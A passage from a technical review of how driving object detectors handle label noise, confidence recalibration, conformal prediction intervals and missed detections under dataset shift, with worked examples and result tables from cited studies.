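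The method assumes that the class is correct, that annotators picked out the right LiDAR points and that their boxes are right on average. Scan-timing errors violate the last assumption because they are systematic. A fast car with many LiDAR points could get a narrow distribution around the wrong position.

The inferred variances can also serve as the label variance τ² in the KL loss for box training. *Labels Are Not Perfect* tested this with ProbPIXOR on KITTI cars. Average precision rose from 88.6% to 92.2% on easy cars, but only from 78.7% to 79.2% on hard ones. Giving every label the same variance of 0.001 did slightly better on hard cars, at 79.5%, even though individual estimates ought to help most there. The case for estimating each label's variance separately is therefore weak, at least for improving accuracy.

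### Jaccard IoU

Ordinary IoU compares a detection with one exact box. Wang and colleagues proposed Jaccard IoU, or JIoU, to compare two distributions over space. Each plausible box spreads a total probability of 1 evenly over its own area, and averaging over the plausible boxes gives a density p(u) for each location u. For a label with density p₁ and a detection with density p₂:

JIoU = ∫_{R₁∩R₂} [ ∫_{R₁∪R₂} max( p₁(u′)/p₁(u), p₂(u′)/p₂(u) ) du′ ]⁻¹ du

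R₁ and R₂ are the regions where the densities are above zero. If both boxes are certain, JIoU equals IoU.

Suppose only the front of a van is visible, and the van is equally likely to be 4 or 8 metres long. If the annotator drew the short box, a 4-metre detection has an IoU of 1 and an 8-metre detection has an IoU of 0.5. If the annotator drew the long box, the scores are reversed. Scoring against the label distribution instead gives both detections a JIoU of 0.75.

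One limit of JIoU is that different box distributions can have the same density. A label equally likely to cover the left or right half of a two-metre strip has the same density as a box that certainly covers the whole strip. The JIoU between them is 1, although a planner would treat the two cases differently. The score also depends on the label model's prior and assumptions, and the published tests cover only vehicles. JIoU penalises errors on a vehicle's hidden sides less, which is fair to the detector, but the car still has to avoid the whole vehicle.

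The choice between IoU and JIoU can change how detectors rank. Among the six LiDAR detectors in *Labels Are Not Perfect*, STD had a higher mean average precision than PointRCNN under IoU (72.3% vs. 71.9%) but a lower one under JIoU (67.0% vs. 68.4%).

### Measured disagreement and error rates

Even careful annotators draw different boxes. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo dataset, describes labelling by highly experienced annotators and several rounds of verification. For *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), 12 people relabelled vehicles in five Waymo sequences. Across about 2,300 labels, the boxes had an intersection over union (IoU) of about 81% in three dimensions and 88% seen from above. For scale, moving a car's box by 20 centimetres lengthwise and 10 centimetres sideways lowers the IoU seen from above to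 about 82%.

Such differences matter when the matching rule is strict. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) reports that human boxes on the same five sequences had a 3D average precision of 86.5% when a match required an IoU of 0.7, but only 60.5% when it required 0.8. A detector that beats people on this measure may partly have learned the original annotators' habits.

KITTI's boxes have similar discrepancies. In *LATTE* (2019), they had an average IoU of 86.0% with an expert's LiDAR boxes. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues relabelled 97 of KITTI's camera images and found that the original boxes had an IoU of 84.7% with the corrected ones. A detector's boxes were closer to the corrected ones, at 86.9%.

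Missing labels are a larger problem, but their number depends heavily on what counts as an error. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) used a lenient definition, which includes any object whose soft label is at least 0.5, and a strict one, which requires a soft label of at least 0.8 and a height of at least 40 pixels. Percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

| Dataset (original labels) | Definition | Missing | Misplaced box | Wrong class |
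|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (39,597) | Lenient | 22,710 (57.4%) | 7,167 (18.1%) | 1,026 (2.6%) |
| KITTI (39,597) | Strict | 961 (2.4%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 479 (1.2%) |
| Cityscapes (62,649) | Lenient | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,385 (3.8%) | 85 (0.1%) |
| Cityscapes (62,649) | Strict | 2,229 (3.6%) | 1,318 (2.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

The relabelling includes objects that KITTI's creators deliberately left unlabelled in regions marked "don't care", so the 57.4% reflects these omissions as well as mistakes. Experts who reviewed 600 KITTI images found that the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new labels still missed 11.6%.

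Penquitt and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels. They found 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 misplaced boxes, counting only people at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" regions. They put the error rate at 18% or more, based on the 206 errors that remained when they required a soft label of 0.8. Counting only people at least 40 pixels tall leaves 129 errors, or about 13% by the same formula.

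Missing labels can make a well-calibrated detector look overconfident. Suppose 100 detections have a score of 0.9 and 80 match a label. If 10 of the other 20 are real people whom the annotators missed, the true precision is 90%, but the measured precision is 80%.

Detectors can also learn to miss the objects that a dataset leaves unlabeled. RT-DETR, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5% in average precision against those labels and 27.3% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from text descriptions, scored 29.2% against the original labels and 39.4% against the new ones, probably because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects.

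### Ambiguity or careless work

Disagreement between annotators probably reflects real ambiguity if it persists when they work carefully from clear instructions, and if it rises with distance, darkness or occlusion. Careless annotators also make errors on easy images, but a second look usually removes these. Vague labelling guides can also cause disagreement. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) lists ambiguous instructions, wrong class labels and disagreement between annotators as separate problems.

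Whether a label counts as an error can depend on the sensor. *AutoVDC* (2025) identified 39 wrong annotations in KITTI, including boxes around objects that were almost completely hidden from the camera but may have been present in the 3D data. Such a label could be valid for a LiDAR detector but useless for a camera detector.

Training labels should preserve annotators' disagreement when it reflects real ambiguity, but careless errors need correcting. If one annotator in ten clicks the wrong button on a clearly visible pedestrian, the soft label becomes 0.9, and the network learns to be underconfident in an obvious case.

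In the KITTI recheck, asking 11 people the single question "Is it a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred errors, and Penquitt and colleagues (2025) conclude that low-quality relabelling adds more errors to a dataset than it removes. Three of them worked for Quality Match, a company that checks datasets, so they had some commercial interest in that conclusion.

Reviewers may also focus on the wrong boxes. In a 120-person experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, people correcting a detector's boxes were less likely to change a box when its predicted uncertainty was high. Colouring the box edges by uncertainty reversed this, but the average IoU with the corrected labels rose only from 88.3% to 89.0%.

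Another option is to remove ambiguous objects. Schwirten and colleagues measure ambiguity on a scale from 0 to 1:

α = 1 − (1 − n_?/n) · 2 · |n_yes/(n − n_?) − ½|

Let n be the number of answers to whether an object is human, of which n_yes are "yes" and n_? are "can't tell". If everyone answers "can't tell", α is set to 1. α is 0.8 for six "yes" and four "no" answers, and 0 for ten "yes" answers.

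Removing objects with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more from the training data of EuroCity Persons, a pedestrian dataset, gave the retrained detector higher precision and slightly lower recall. The ambiguity was estimated from answers that a model had predicted rather than from real votes. The detector did worse on heavily occluded pedestrians because ambiguous objects were often occluded, so the pruning had removed many occluded examples.

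Pruning ambiguous objects is riskier in a test set, where it improved every metric for both detectors although neither detector had changed. If a team corrects careless errors but keeps the ambiguous objects and reports results for them separately, it can still see how the detector handles cases such as half-hidden pedestrians.

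## Correcting confidence after training: recalibration and conformal prediction

Recalibration adjusts a trained network's predicted uncertainty using held-out data, while conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to build intervals or sets with a guaranteed average coverage. Neither method changes the network's weights, so both suit a detector that a team has already tuned and does not want to retrain. The held-out data must be labelled and must resemble what the car encounters on the road.

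### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides the raw class scores z by a single fitted number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With T = 2, the earlier raw scores of 8 for "pedestrian" and 3 for "cyclist" give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.924 instead of 0.993. Engineers choose the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on the held-out data, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) described temperature scaling as the simplest of the methods it compared and often the most effective.

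In detectors that apply a sigmoid, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), to each raw score ℓ, temperature scaling gives σ(ℓ/T), so a raw score of 0 always yields 0.5. Platt scaling adds a second fitted number, which removes this restriction:

s′ = σ(aℓ + b)

Isotonic regression takes the score s itself and fits a step function m that never decreases. If y_i is 1 for a correct detection and 0 for a false one, the fitted function minimises:

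Σ_i (m(s_i) − y_i)²

*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) describes pair-adjacent violators, the usual algorithm for isotonic regression. It sorts the examples by score and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they decrease as the score increases. For example, if five detections, from lowest to highest score, are false, real, false, real and real, their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The algorithm averages the second and third because the outcome drops between them, so the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

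The 200 detections used earlier to explain D-ECE show how the methods differ. Of these, 75% of those scored 0.9 and 45% of those scored 0.5 were correct.

| Method | Input | Fitted values | Output for 0.9 | Output for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Raw score | T = 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Platt scaling | Raw score | a = 0.59, b = −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Isotonic regression | Score | One value per step | 0.75 | 0.45 |

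More flexible corrections need more data. When Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each of ten classes to a LiDAR detector, temperature scaling had 10 parameters, Platt scaling 20 and isotonic regression 1,364. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) warns that isotonic regression overfits small samples and describes Platt scaling as more suitable when data are scarce. The correction also has to be fitted on data the network was not trained on, because a network may separate its training examples perfectly, and isotonic regression would then output only 0 and 1.

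These corrections cannot reverse the order of two scores within a class, so they hardly affect mean average precision. They also cannot recover a pedestrian that the detector missed. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* adds the box's position and size to the correction's inputs, because the error in a score may depend on them.

The same procedures can recalibrate box variances. Temperature scaling divides each variance by a fitted number, so the distribution stays Gaussian. Isotonic regression maps stated coverage to observed coverage, which changes the shape of the distribution. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) favours keeping the Gaussian because Kalman filters in the tracker assume one. It also notes that both methods optimise the average over the recalibration data and do not guarantee a better variance for each detection.

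Some developers add a calibration penalty during training instead. In 2023, *Beyond Classification* cited evidence that such training copes better with distribution shift than later correction. More recent comparisons favour later correction, at least on data similar to the training data. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues found that isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR, a detector with calibration built into its training, by more than 7 percentage points of D-ECE on COCO. In the nuScenes tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, a camera detector trained with Cal-DETR's method had a D-ECE of 9.3%, compared with 8.6% for the plain detector and 3.0% after class-wise isotonic regression. However, Cal-DETR was designed for two-dimensional detection, so the nuScenes test may understate how well it works.

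### Why a fixed correction fails under shift

A correction that depends only on the score cannot be right in both clear weather and fog if the share of real detections at that score differs between them. Suppose that in clear weather 1,000 detections have a score of 0.9, of which 750 are real pedestrians and 250 are false alarms. A correction fitted to these detections maps 0.9 to 0.75. If half as many real pedestrians get that score in fog and the number of false alarms stays the same, 375 of 625 detections are real, or 60%, but the corrected score is still 0.75.

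Good calibration would not recover the objects that a detector misses in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that isotonic regression improved calibration on foggy street images in tests by Kuzucu and colleagues, but fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate. Developers also commonly choose the score threshold on familiar data, which does not guarantee any limit on the share of objects the detector will miss in fog.

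### A correction that varies with familiarity

Beemelmanns and colleagues designed Query2Uncertainty to correct confidence differently for familiar and unfamiliar detections. It uses the object queries of DETR-type detectors, which after the last decoder layer are vectors of 256 numbers. The detector computes the class, box and variances of one candidate object from each vector, so the vector describes that object alone, whereas a feature taken from the whole image would mix the object with its surroundings.

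After training, they ran the detector on the training set again and kept the vectors of all queries that had matched a real object. To these they fitted one normalising flow per class. A normalising flow is a network f that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, here a Gaussian, through reversible steps. The density at a query vector v is:

log q(v) = log N(f(v)) + log |det ∂f/∂v|

The first term is the Gaussian density of the transformed vector, and the second accounts for how much f stretches the space around v. During driving, the software combines the class densities, weighted by how common each class is. It then takes the logarithm of the result and computes d, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average on the calibration data. An unfamiliar query has a negative d.

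The density-aware version of temperature scaling replaces T with:

T(d) = T · (1 + γ tanh(kd))

The fitted number k sets how sensitive the temperature is to density, and γ, set to 0.2, limits the change in temperature to 20%. If T is 1.5, an original score of 0.90 becomes 0.81 at average density and can vary only between 0.77 and 0.86, however unusual the object is. The isotonic version has no such limit because it fits its step function to a weighted sum of the score and d. For boxes, the software multiplies each variance by a similarly bounded factor.

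The team fitted these corrections on 40% of the nuScenes validation set and tested them on the other 60%. The fitting data contained no artificial corruption, so the sensitivity to density came entirely from ordinary variation between scenes. For the shifted tests, they used MultiCorrupt, which adds simulated weather and sensor faults to nuScenes at three levels of severity. The table shows D-ECE in per cent, averaged over classes and score thresholds.

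| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, clean | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic, one for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic with density, one for all classes | 7.2 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Isotonic, one per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic with density, one per class | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary recalibration barely improves calibration under corruption, but for the camera detector this holds only when one correction serves all classes. A fixed correction for each class cut the detector's error under corruption from 13.0% to 7.4%, and the reduction was also about 5.6 percentage points without corruption. Even with this correction, the error was more than twice as high on corrupted images as on clean ones.

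Adding density to the class-wise correction lowered the error under corruption by only 0.24 points for the camera detector and 0.18 for LiDAR. Fitting each class separately mattered far more. The camera average also conceals opposite effects:

| Camera corruption | Class-wise isotonic, D-ECE (%) | With density, D-ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Motion blur | 6.3 | 6.7 |
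| Excess brightness | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Darkness | 8.4 | 6.5 |

Without darkness, the average would be 7.2% for the fixed correction and 7.4% with density. On LiDAR, density also raised the error in fog, from 6.4% to 7.0%, and in snow, from 7.4% to 9.0%. It helped when the LiDAR had fewer beams or was out of alignment. A low density indicates that a query is unusual but not whether its score is too high. If fog has already lowered the detector's scores, lowering them further could make it underconfident, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

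The results are better on LaECE, which also accounts for position. Density lowered LaECE from 24.3% to 22.2% for the corrupted camera images, with an improvement under every corruption. It lowered LaECE from 11.1% to 9.3% for LiDAR.

Adding density to the correction helped more in a new city. The team trained and calibrated a camera detector on the Boston scenes of nuScenes and tested it on the Singapore scenes. D-ECE was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with class-wise isotonic regression and 3.6% with density added. The further 1.5-point reduction is large enough to matter, but it comes from one detector, one pair of cities and one dataset, whose recording vehicles carried the same kinds of sensors in both cities.

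Under corruption, the density-aware correction reduced the average coverage gap for box centres from 3.8 to 3.5 percentage points with the camera and from 5.3 to 4.0 with LiDAR. The distance-only baseline did much worse, with the camera detector's gap rising from 2.4 points on clean images to 7.4 under corruption. In Singapore, the gap for box centres was 10.1 points without correction, 8.6 with temperature scaling and 8.4 with the density-aware correction. A planner would still get intervals with substantially wrong coverage, although Beemelmanns and colleagues call this performance robust.

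Evaluating the flows for 300 queries took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. A mixture of Gaussians took 0.6 milliseconds, but it barely lowered the camera detector's D-ECE under corruption, from 7.45% without any density model to 7.43%. For boxes, the mixture kept most of the improvement.

### Ensembles and dropout in the same tests

Neither deep ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout improved calibration on clean nuScenes data. With the camera, D-ECE was 8.6% for the plain detector, 9.1% for a six-member ensemble and 9.5% for six dropout passes. With LiDAR, it was 15.5% for the plain detector, 16.0% for the ensemble and 16.5% for dropout. The methods differed much more on box centres, where the camera detector's coverage gap was 28.9 points with the ensemble and 35.9 with dropout, but 4.4 with a variance head.

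Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the merging of neighbouring objects described earlier, and a further result supports this explanation. With the same clustering settings, doubling the ensemble from six members to twelve lowered mean average precision from 27.5% to 23.5%, whereas more members should normally help. The software also discarded any object that appeared in only one of the sets, which removed some of the most uncertain detections before their uncertainty was measured. These results are therefore a poor guide to how well the networks' disagreement would measure uncertainty if boxes were matched better.

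### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses held-out errors directly, without assuming that they follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. Suppose engineers have 99 pedestrians whose true distances they know and who played no part in training. They run the detector, compute the absolute error for each pedestrian and sort the errors. For a target coverage of 1 − α and n errors, they take the error at position:

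k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and a target of 90%, k is 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the system reports every new distance as its estimate plus or minus 0.8 metres.

If the new pedestrian comes from the same source as the other 99, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error is therefore 90 in 100. This holds for any detector, although a bad one produces wide intervals.

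The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration examples and the new one does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution meet this condition, but calibrating on daytime data and then driving at night violates it. Consecutive video frames also need care, because 1,000 frames of the same few pedestrians contain much less information than 1,000 separate encounters.

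The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points when each set has 99 errors, and about 1 point when each has 999. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026), Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues repeat the common advice to collect about 1,000 calibration examples per class, though their datasets had too few for some classes. With fewer than nine examples, conformal prediction cannot give a finite interval with a 90% guarantee.

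For classification, conformal prediction outputs a set of labels. A common error measure is 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the true class. If the error threshold chosen from the calibration data is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. A detection with probabilities of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "car" would get the set {pedestrian, cyclist}.

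### Intervals for whole boxes

A two-dimensional box has four coordinates, and the intervals for all four must contain the true values at once. If each interval has 90% coverage, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 40%, so the box is guaranteed only 60% coverage. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by four, so a 90% guarantee for the box requires 97.5% coverage for each coordinate. The correction is conservative because errors in the four coordinates tend to occur together. When Ries and colleagues set the coordinate target to 90%, their intervals contained about 75% of whole boxes on KITTI, above the guaranteed 60%.

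Fixed margins suit some objects badly. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, found that margins wide enough for small objects left large ones with far too little coverage. One remedy divides each calibration error by the network's own uncertainty estimate:

r = |y − ŷ| / σ(x)

The interval is then ŷ ± q·σ(x), where q is the selected value of r. If q is 2, a nearby pedestrian with a σ of 0.2 metres gets a margin of 0.4 metres, and a distant one with a σ of 0.8 metres gets 1.6. The guarantee holds even if σ is a poor estimate of the error, although the intervals become less useful. Timans and colleagues took σ from an ensemble. They also tried a network that predicts the lower and upper ends of the interval, which the conformal step then moves outward or inward. Both methods gave more even coverage across object sizes,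 with slightly wider intervals.

Ries and colleagues used a variance head instead, which needs only one pass. On KITTI, the average overlap between the enlarged boxes and the true ones was 75.0% with fixed margins and 80.4% with scaled margins. Recalibrating the variances first made little difference, because the conformal step already corrects their overall size.

Different classes need different box margins, but the detector may have the class wrong. Timans and colleagues therefore start with a set of labels that has 99% coverage and use the widest margin of any class in it. If the set contains pedestrian, with a margin of 8 pixels, and cyclist, with a margin of 12, the box gets a 12-pixel margin. They multiply the 99% label guarantee by the 90% box guarantee to get 89.1%. Ries and colleagues object that this treats the two steps as independent, although occlusion makes both harder. The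 dispute makes little difference at these settings, because adding the permitted errors of 1% and 10% guarantees 89% coverage without assuming independence.

Conformal corrections can be large. With a 90% target on COCO, Timans and colleagues found that intervals based on an ensemble's spread contained all four coordinates for only 21% of boxes, and intervals from a detector with a variance head did so for 8%. Conformal intervals reached 88%, but they averaged 55 pixels wide, compared with 12 for the ensemble and 7 for the variance head. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), the original boxes fully enclosed 10.6% of the detected signals, and adding a conformal margin raised this to 92.1%.

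### What average coverage leaves out

Average coverage can hide poor coverage of a rare class or poor results at night. Calibrating each class separately gives every class its own guarantee, if the team has enough examples of it. The team can do the same for other groups, such as night-time pedestrians, but each group needs its own calibration data. Timans and colleagues note that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the distribution.

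Missed objects are a more serious gap, because the guarantee applies only to real objects that the detector found. If the detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians and 90% of their intervals are correct, the planner has a correct interval for 54 of the 100.

Conformal risk control can address some of this by controlling an average loss instead of coverage. Given n calibration images and a loss between 0 and 1 that shrinks as a setting becomes more cautious, engineers adjust the setting until:

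(Σ losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 images and α = 0.1, the losses must total no more than 9. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) defines the loss as the share of an object's pixels outside the predicted region, so a box that cuts off a hand has a smaller loss than one that misses half the person.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) applies the idea to the score threshold. An image has a loss of 1 if the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are real objects, even if it is only one short. Lowering the threshold keeps more boxes and reduces the loss. This is a step towards controlling misses, but the loss depends only on the number of boxes, not on which objects they cover, so a false detection on a bin can offset a missed pedestrian beside it. Lowering the threshold also can't recover a pedestrian for whom the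 network produced no box.

### Weighted and adaptive versions

If conditions change in a known way, weighted conformal prediction can adjust for it. It gives each calibration example a weight w(x), equal to the probability of such an input on the road divided by its probability in the calibration data. The method then takes the smallest error q for which:

Σ_{i: r_i ≤ q} w_i / (Σ_i w_i + w_new) ≥ 1 − α

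Suppose fog makes up 20% of the calibration data but 50% of the driving. Foggy examples get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and clear ones 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so each error in fog counts four times as much as an error in clear weather. This works only if the distribution of errors for a given input stays the same and the calibration data include some fog. Engineers also have to estimate the weights, which is hard for high-dimensional camera images, and inaccurate weights weaken the guarantee.

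A different approach updates the permitted error rate during operation:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. After a miss, α_t falls and the next interval widens. Long-run average coverage then approaches the target even if conditions keep changing, but the system may miss repeatedly before it adapts. The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction. It therefore suits forecasts better than detections, because the car can observe where a pedestrian went but has no annotator to supply the true box.

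What a test under shift shows depends on where the calibration data came from. Ries and colleagues trained a detector on BDD and applied it to CODA, a dataset of unusual road scenes. With fixed margins, coverage fell only from 74% to 72%. However, they describe randomly splitting the data in each experiment into 80% for calibration and 20% for testing. If they split CODA this way too, the margins were calibrated on the same kind of scenes they were tested on, even though the detector was not trained on them. The result would then show that fresh labelled data can restore coverage, but it would be little evidence of how well a car's existing margins would hold in a new place. They name weighted conformal prediction as future work.

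### Abstaining from uncertain answers

Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, combine conformal label sets with a rule for abstaining. Their error measure is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the true class. The label set contains every class whose −log p is below the usual conformal threshold. The system abstains if even the most probable class has a −log p above a second threshold, which they choose to maximise the difference between the rates of correct and unnecessary abstentions on the calibration data.

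The study uses no driving data, although its title refers to autonomous systems. It tests classification of single objects from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which contain ordinary photographs, and from ModelNet40, a set of 3D computer models that stands in for LiDAR. It applies simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur to the images and shapes at increasing severity.

| Dataset | Lowest coverage reported (%) | Average labels per set, mild to severe | Highest abstention rate (%) |
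|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 (motion blur) | 1.9 to 6.8 | 58.0 (motion blur) |
| ImageNet | 90.0 (fog; no figures for the rest) | 8.8 to 21.1 | 63.4 (rain) |
| ModelNet40 | Above 84.5 | 1.2 to 2.3 | 46.0 (rain) |

The abstract reports coverage above 90% and abstention that rises from 13.5% to 63.4% with severity. However, coverage on CIFAR-100 fell from 92.3% to 77.2%, which conflicts with the first claim. The abstention range combines the lowest rate on ModelNet40 with the highest on ImageNet. Within a single dataset the increase was smaller, for example from 27% to 58% on CIFAR-100 under motion blur.

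The conformal guarantee covers label sets for inputs that are exchangeable with the calibration data. It does not extend to images with heavier rain or blur, where coverage fell to 77.2%. The sets grew as conditions worsened, because the network spread its probability over more classes, but not enough to maintain 90% coverage. The abstention threshold has no coverage guarantee even on familiar data, and 90% coverage over all inputs does not imply 90% coverage over the inputs on which the system does not abstain.

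Kumar and colleagues also report that abstention separated reliable from unreliable predictions with an AUROC of up to 0.995 on ImageNet. Their formulas count the cases in which the system "should abstain" without defining them, so it is unclear what that figure measures. The system also abstained on about half of the ImageNet images even under mild perturbation, which is too often for a vehicle to stop each time.

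## Confident perception errors in new places, bad weather and with degraded sensors

Detectors make more errors when conditions differ from their training data. Uncertainty estimates are useful in those conditions only if they rise on the outputs that are wrong. The hardest case is an object the detector misses, because without a box there is no confidence score or box variance.

### Objects that are never detected

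A detector can miss a pedestrian by producing no candidate box, giving the box a score below the threshold, or deleting it as a duplicate of a neighbour's. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) identifies five mechanisms behind missed objects in detectors that start from predefined anchor boxes. *Failing to Learn* (2017) had already noted that methods for making classifiers uncertain about unusual inputs cannot directly flag missed objects.

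A separate network can be trained to predict whether the detector has missed something. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained such a monitor on the internal activations of CenterPoint, using LiDAR data from nuScenes. It estimates the probability that CenterPoint has missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. CenterPoint missed at least one in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15%.

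The best version had an AUROC of 0.704. At the threshold that caught 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised an alarm in 76% of the frames without one. Only about 18% of its alarms would be correct, hardly better than the 15% from picking frames at random. CenterPoint's highest confidence score did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so more high scores.

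Results with cameras look better. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, report AUROCs from 0.72, for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, to 0.91, for DETR on KITTI. However, they trained and tested each monitor on the same dataset, so these figures don't show how well the monitors would work in an unfamiliar place. Both monitors also judge whole frames, so an alarm doesn't give the planner the missing object's location.

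A second sensor can provide a location. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on nuScenes and checked which detector found each of 187,544 labelled objects.

| Objects | Both (%) | Camera only (%) | LiDAR only (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
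| Within 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 |

The camera detector found only 27% of the pedestrians that the LiDAR detector missed (13.7 out of 50.8), so comparing the two would not reveal most of those misses. The "neither" column includes some objects that a detector found but misplaced, because a match required a bird's-eye-view IoU above 0.3.

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) uses such a comparison as a yes-or-no check of whether the camera and LiDAR object lists agree within a safety zone around the car. *AutoAgent0* (2026) looks for groups of LiDAR points above the ground that match no detection. It treats them as candidates for inspection, since they could come from a bush, and it does not take invalid LiDAR data as evidence that a space is empty. A second sensor can also expose confident false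 alarms. On KITTI, *VaLID* (2024) found false detections from a LiDAR detector at every level of confidence.

Track history helps with a pedestrian only if the detector found them earlier. In tests by Yatbaz and colleagues, giving the monitor several frames instead of one raised its AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704.

Occupancy networks avoid part of the problem because they provide an uncertainty value for every small cube of space, even where no detector has drawn a box. In an example scene from Heidrich and colleagues, feature density indicated high uncertainty around a construction site with rare road signs, while the other methods did not. But their measurements were on corrupted images, so they don't show how often feature density would reveal a missed object.

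### Average uncertainty and individual errors

Suppose a detector makes 100 detections in clear weather, of which 10 are wrong, and its average uncertainty (1 minus the score) is 0.10. In fog, 30 of 100 are wrong and the average uncertainty is 0.30, so average uncertainty has risen exactly as much as the error rate. But if the 70 correct detections have an uncertainty of 0.40 and the 30 wrong ones have 0.07, the average is still 0.30 even though the detector is confident in every error.

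Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization*, measured average uncertainty for detectors that estimate three-dimensional boxes from a single camera. As they added more random noise to KITTI images, the entropy of the class predictions and the predicted uncertainty about depth both rose. These averages don't show whether the objects with the least accurate position estimates had the highest uncertainty.

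Much of this research follows *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), which compared uncertainty methods for classifiers on increasingly distorted data. Calibration worsened under shift for every method, temperature scaling fitted to clean data helped little, and deep ensembles generally performed best. Later driving studies largely confirm that calibration worsens under shift, but ensembles have had a much less consistent advantage in object detection.

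### New places

Oksuz and colleagues trained a variant of Faster R-CNN on nuImages, a set of street images from the makers of nuScenes, and tested it in a new place using BDD45K, which comes from BDD100K. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, at score thresholds chosen on nuImages data, only 13.2% of the detector's detections were wrong, but it missed 58.1% of the objects. A planner would have received no warning about the missed objects.

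The two datasets also differ in their cameras and weather, so location alone doesn't account for the misses. The test by Beemelmanns and colleagues that moved a detector from Boston to Singapore isolates the effect of location better. But its calibration figures cover only objects that the detector found, as do the box scores on Lyft in the earlier benchmark.

An uncertainty threshold may also fail to carry over to a new dataset. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained four copies of PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, on nuScenes and another four on KITTI. For M overlapping boxes b₁ to b_M around the same car, they measured disagreement as:

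u = 1 − average IoU(b_i, b_j) over all pairs

The system accepts a detection only if u is below a threshold. A threshold chosen on nuScenes accepted about 8% of the wrong detections there but about 25% of those on KITTI, even though disagreement separated right from wrong detections better on KITTI (AUROC 0.905, compared with 0.749 on nuScenes). The threshold was too loose for KITTI because the values of u were lower there. The median u for correct detections was 0.12 on KITTI and 0.23 on nuScenes.

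This test shows that a good AUROC in a new place doesn't justify keeping the old threshold. But each dataset had its own ensemble, so the test doesn't reproduce what happens when a car uses the same ensemble in a new city.

### Weather and darkness

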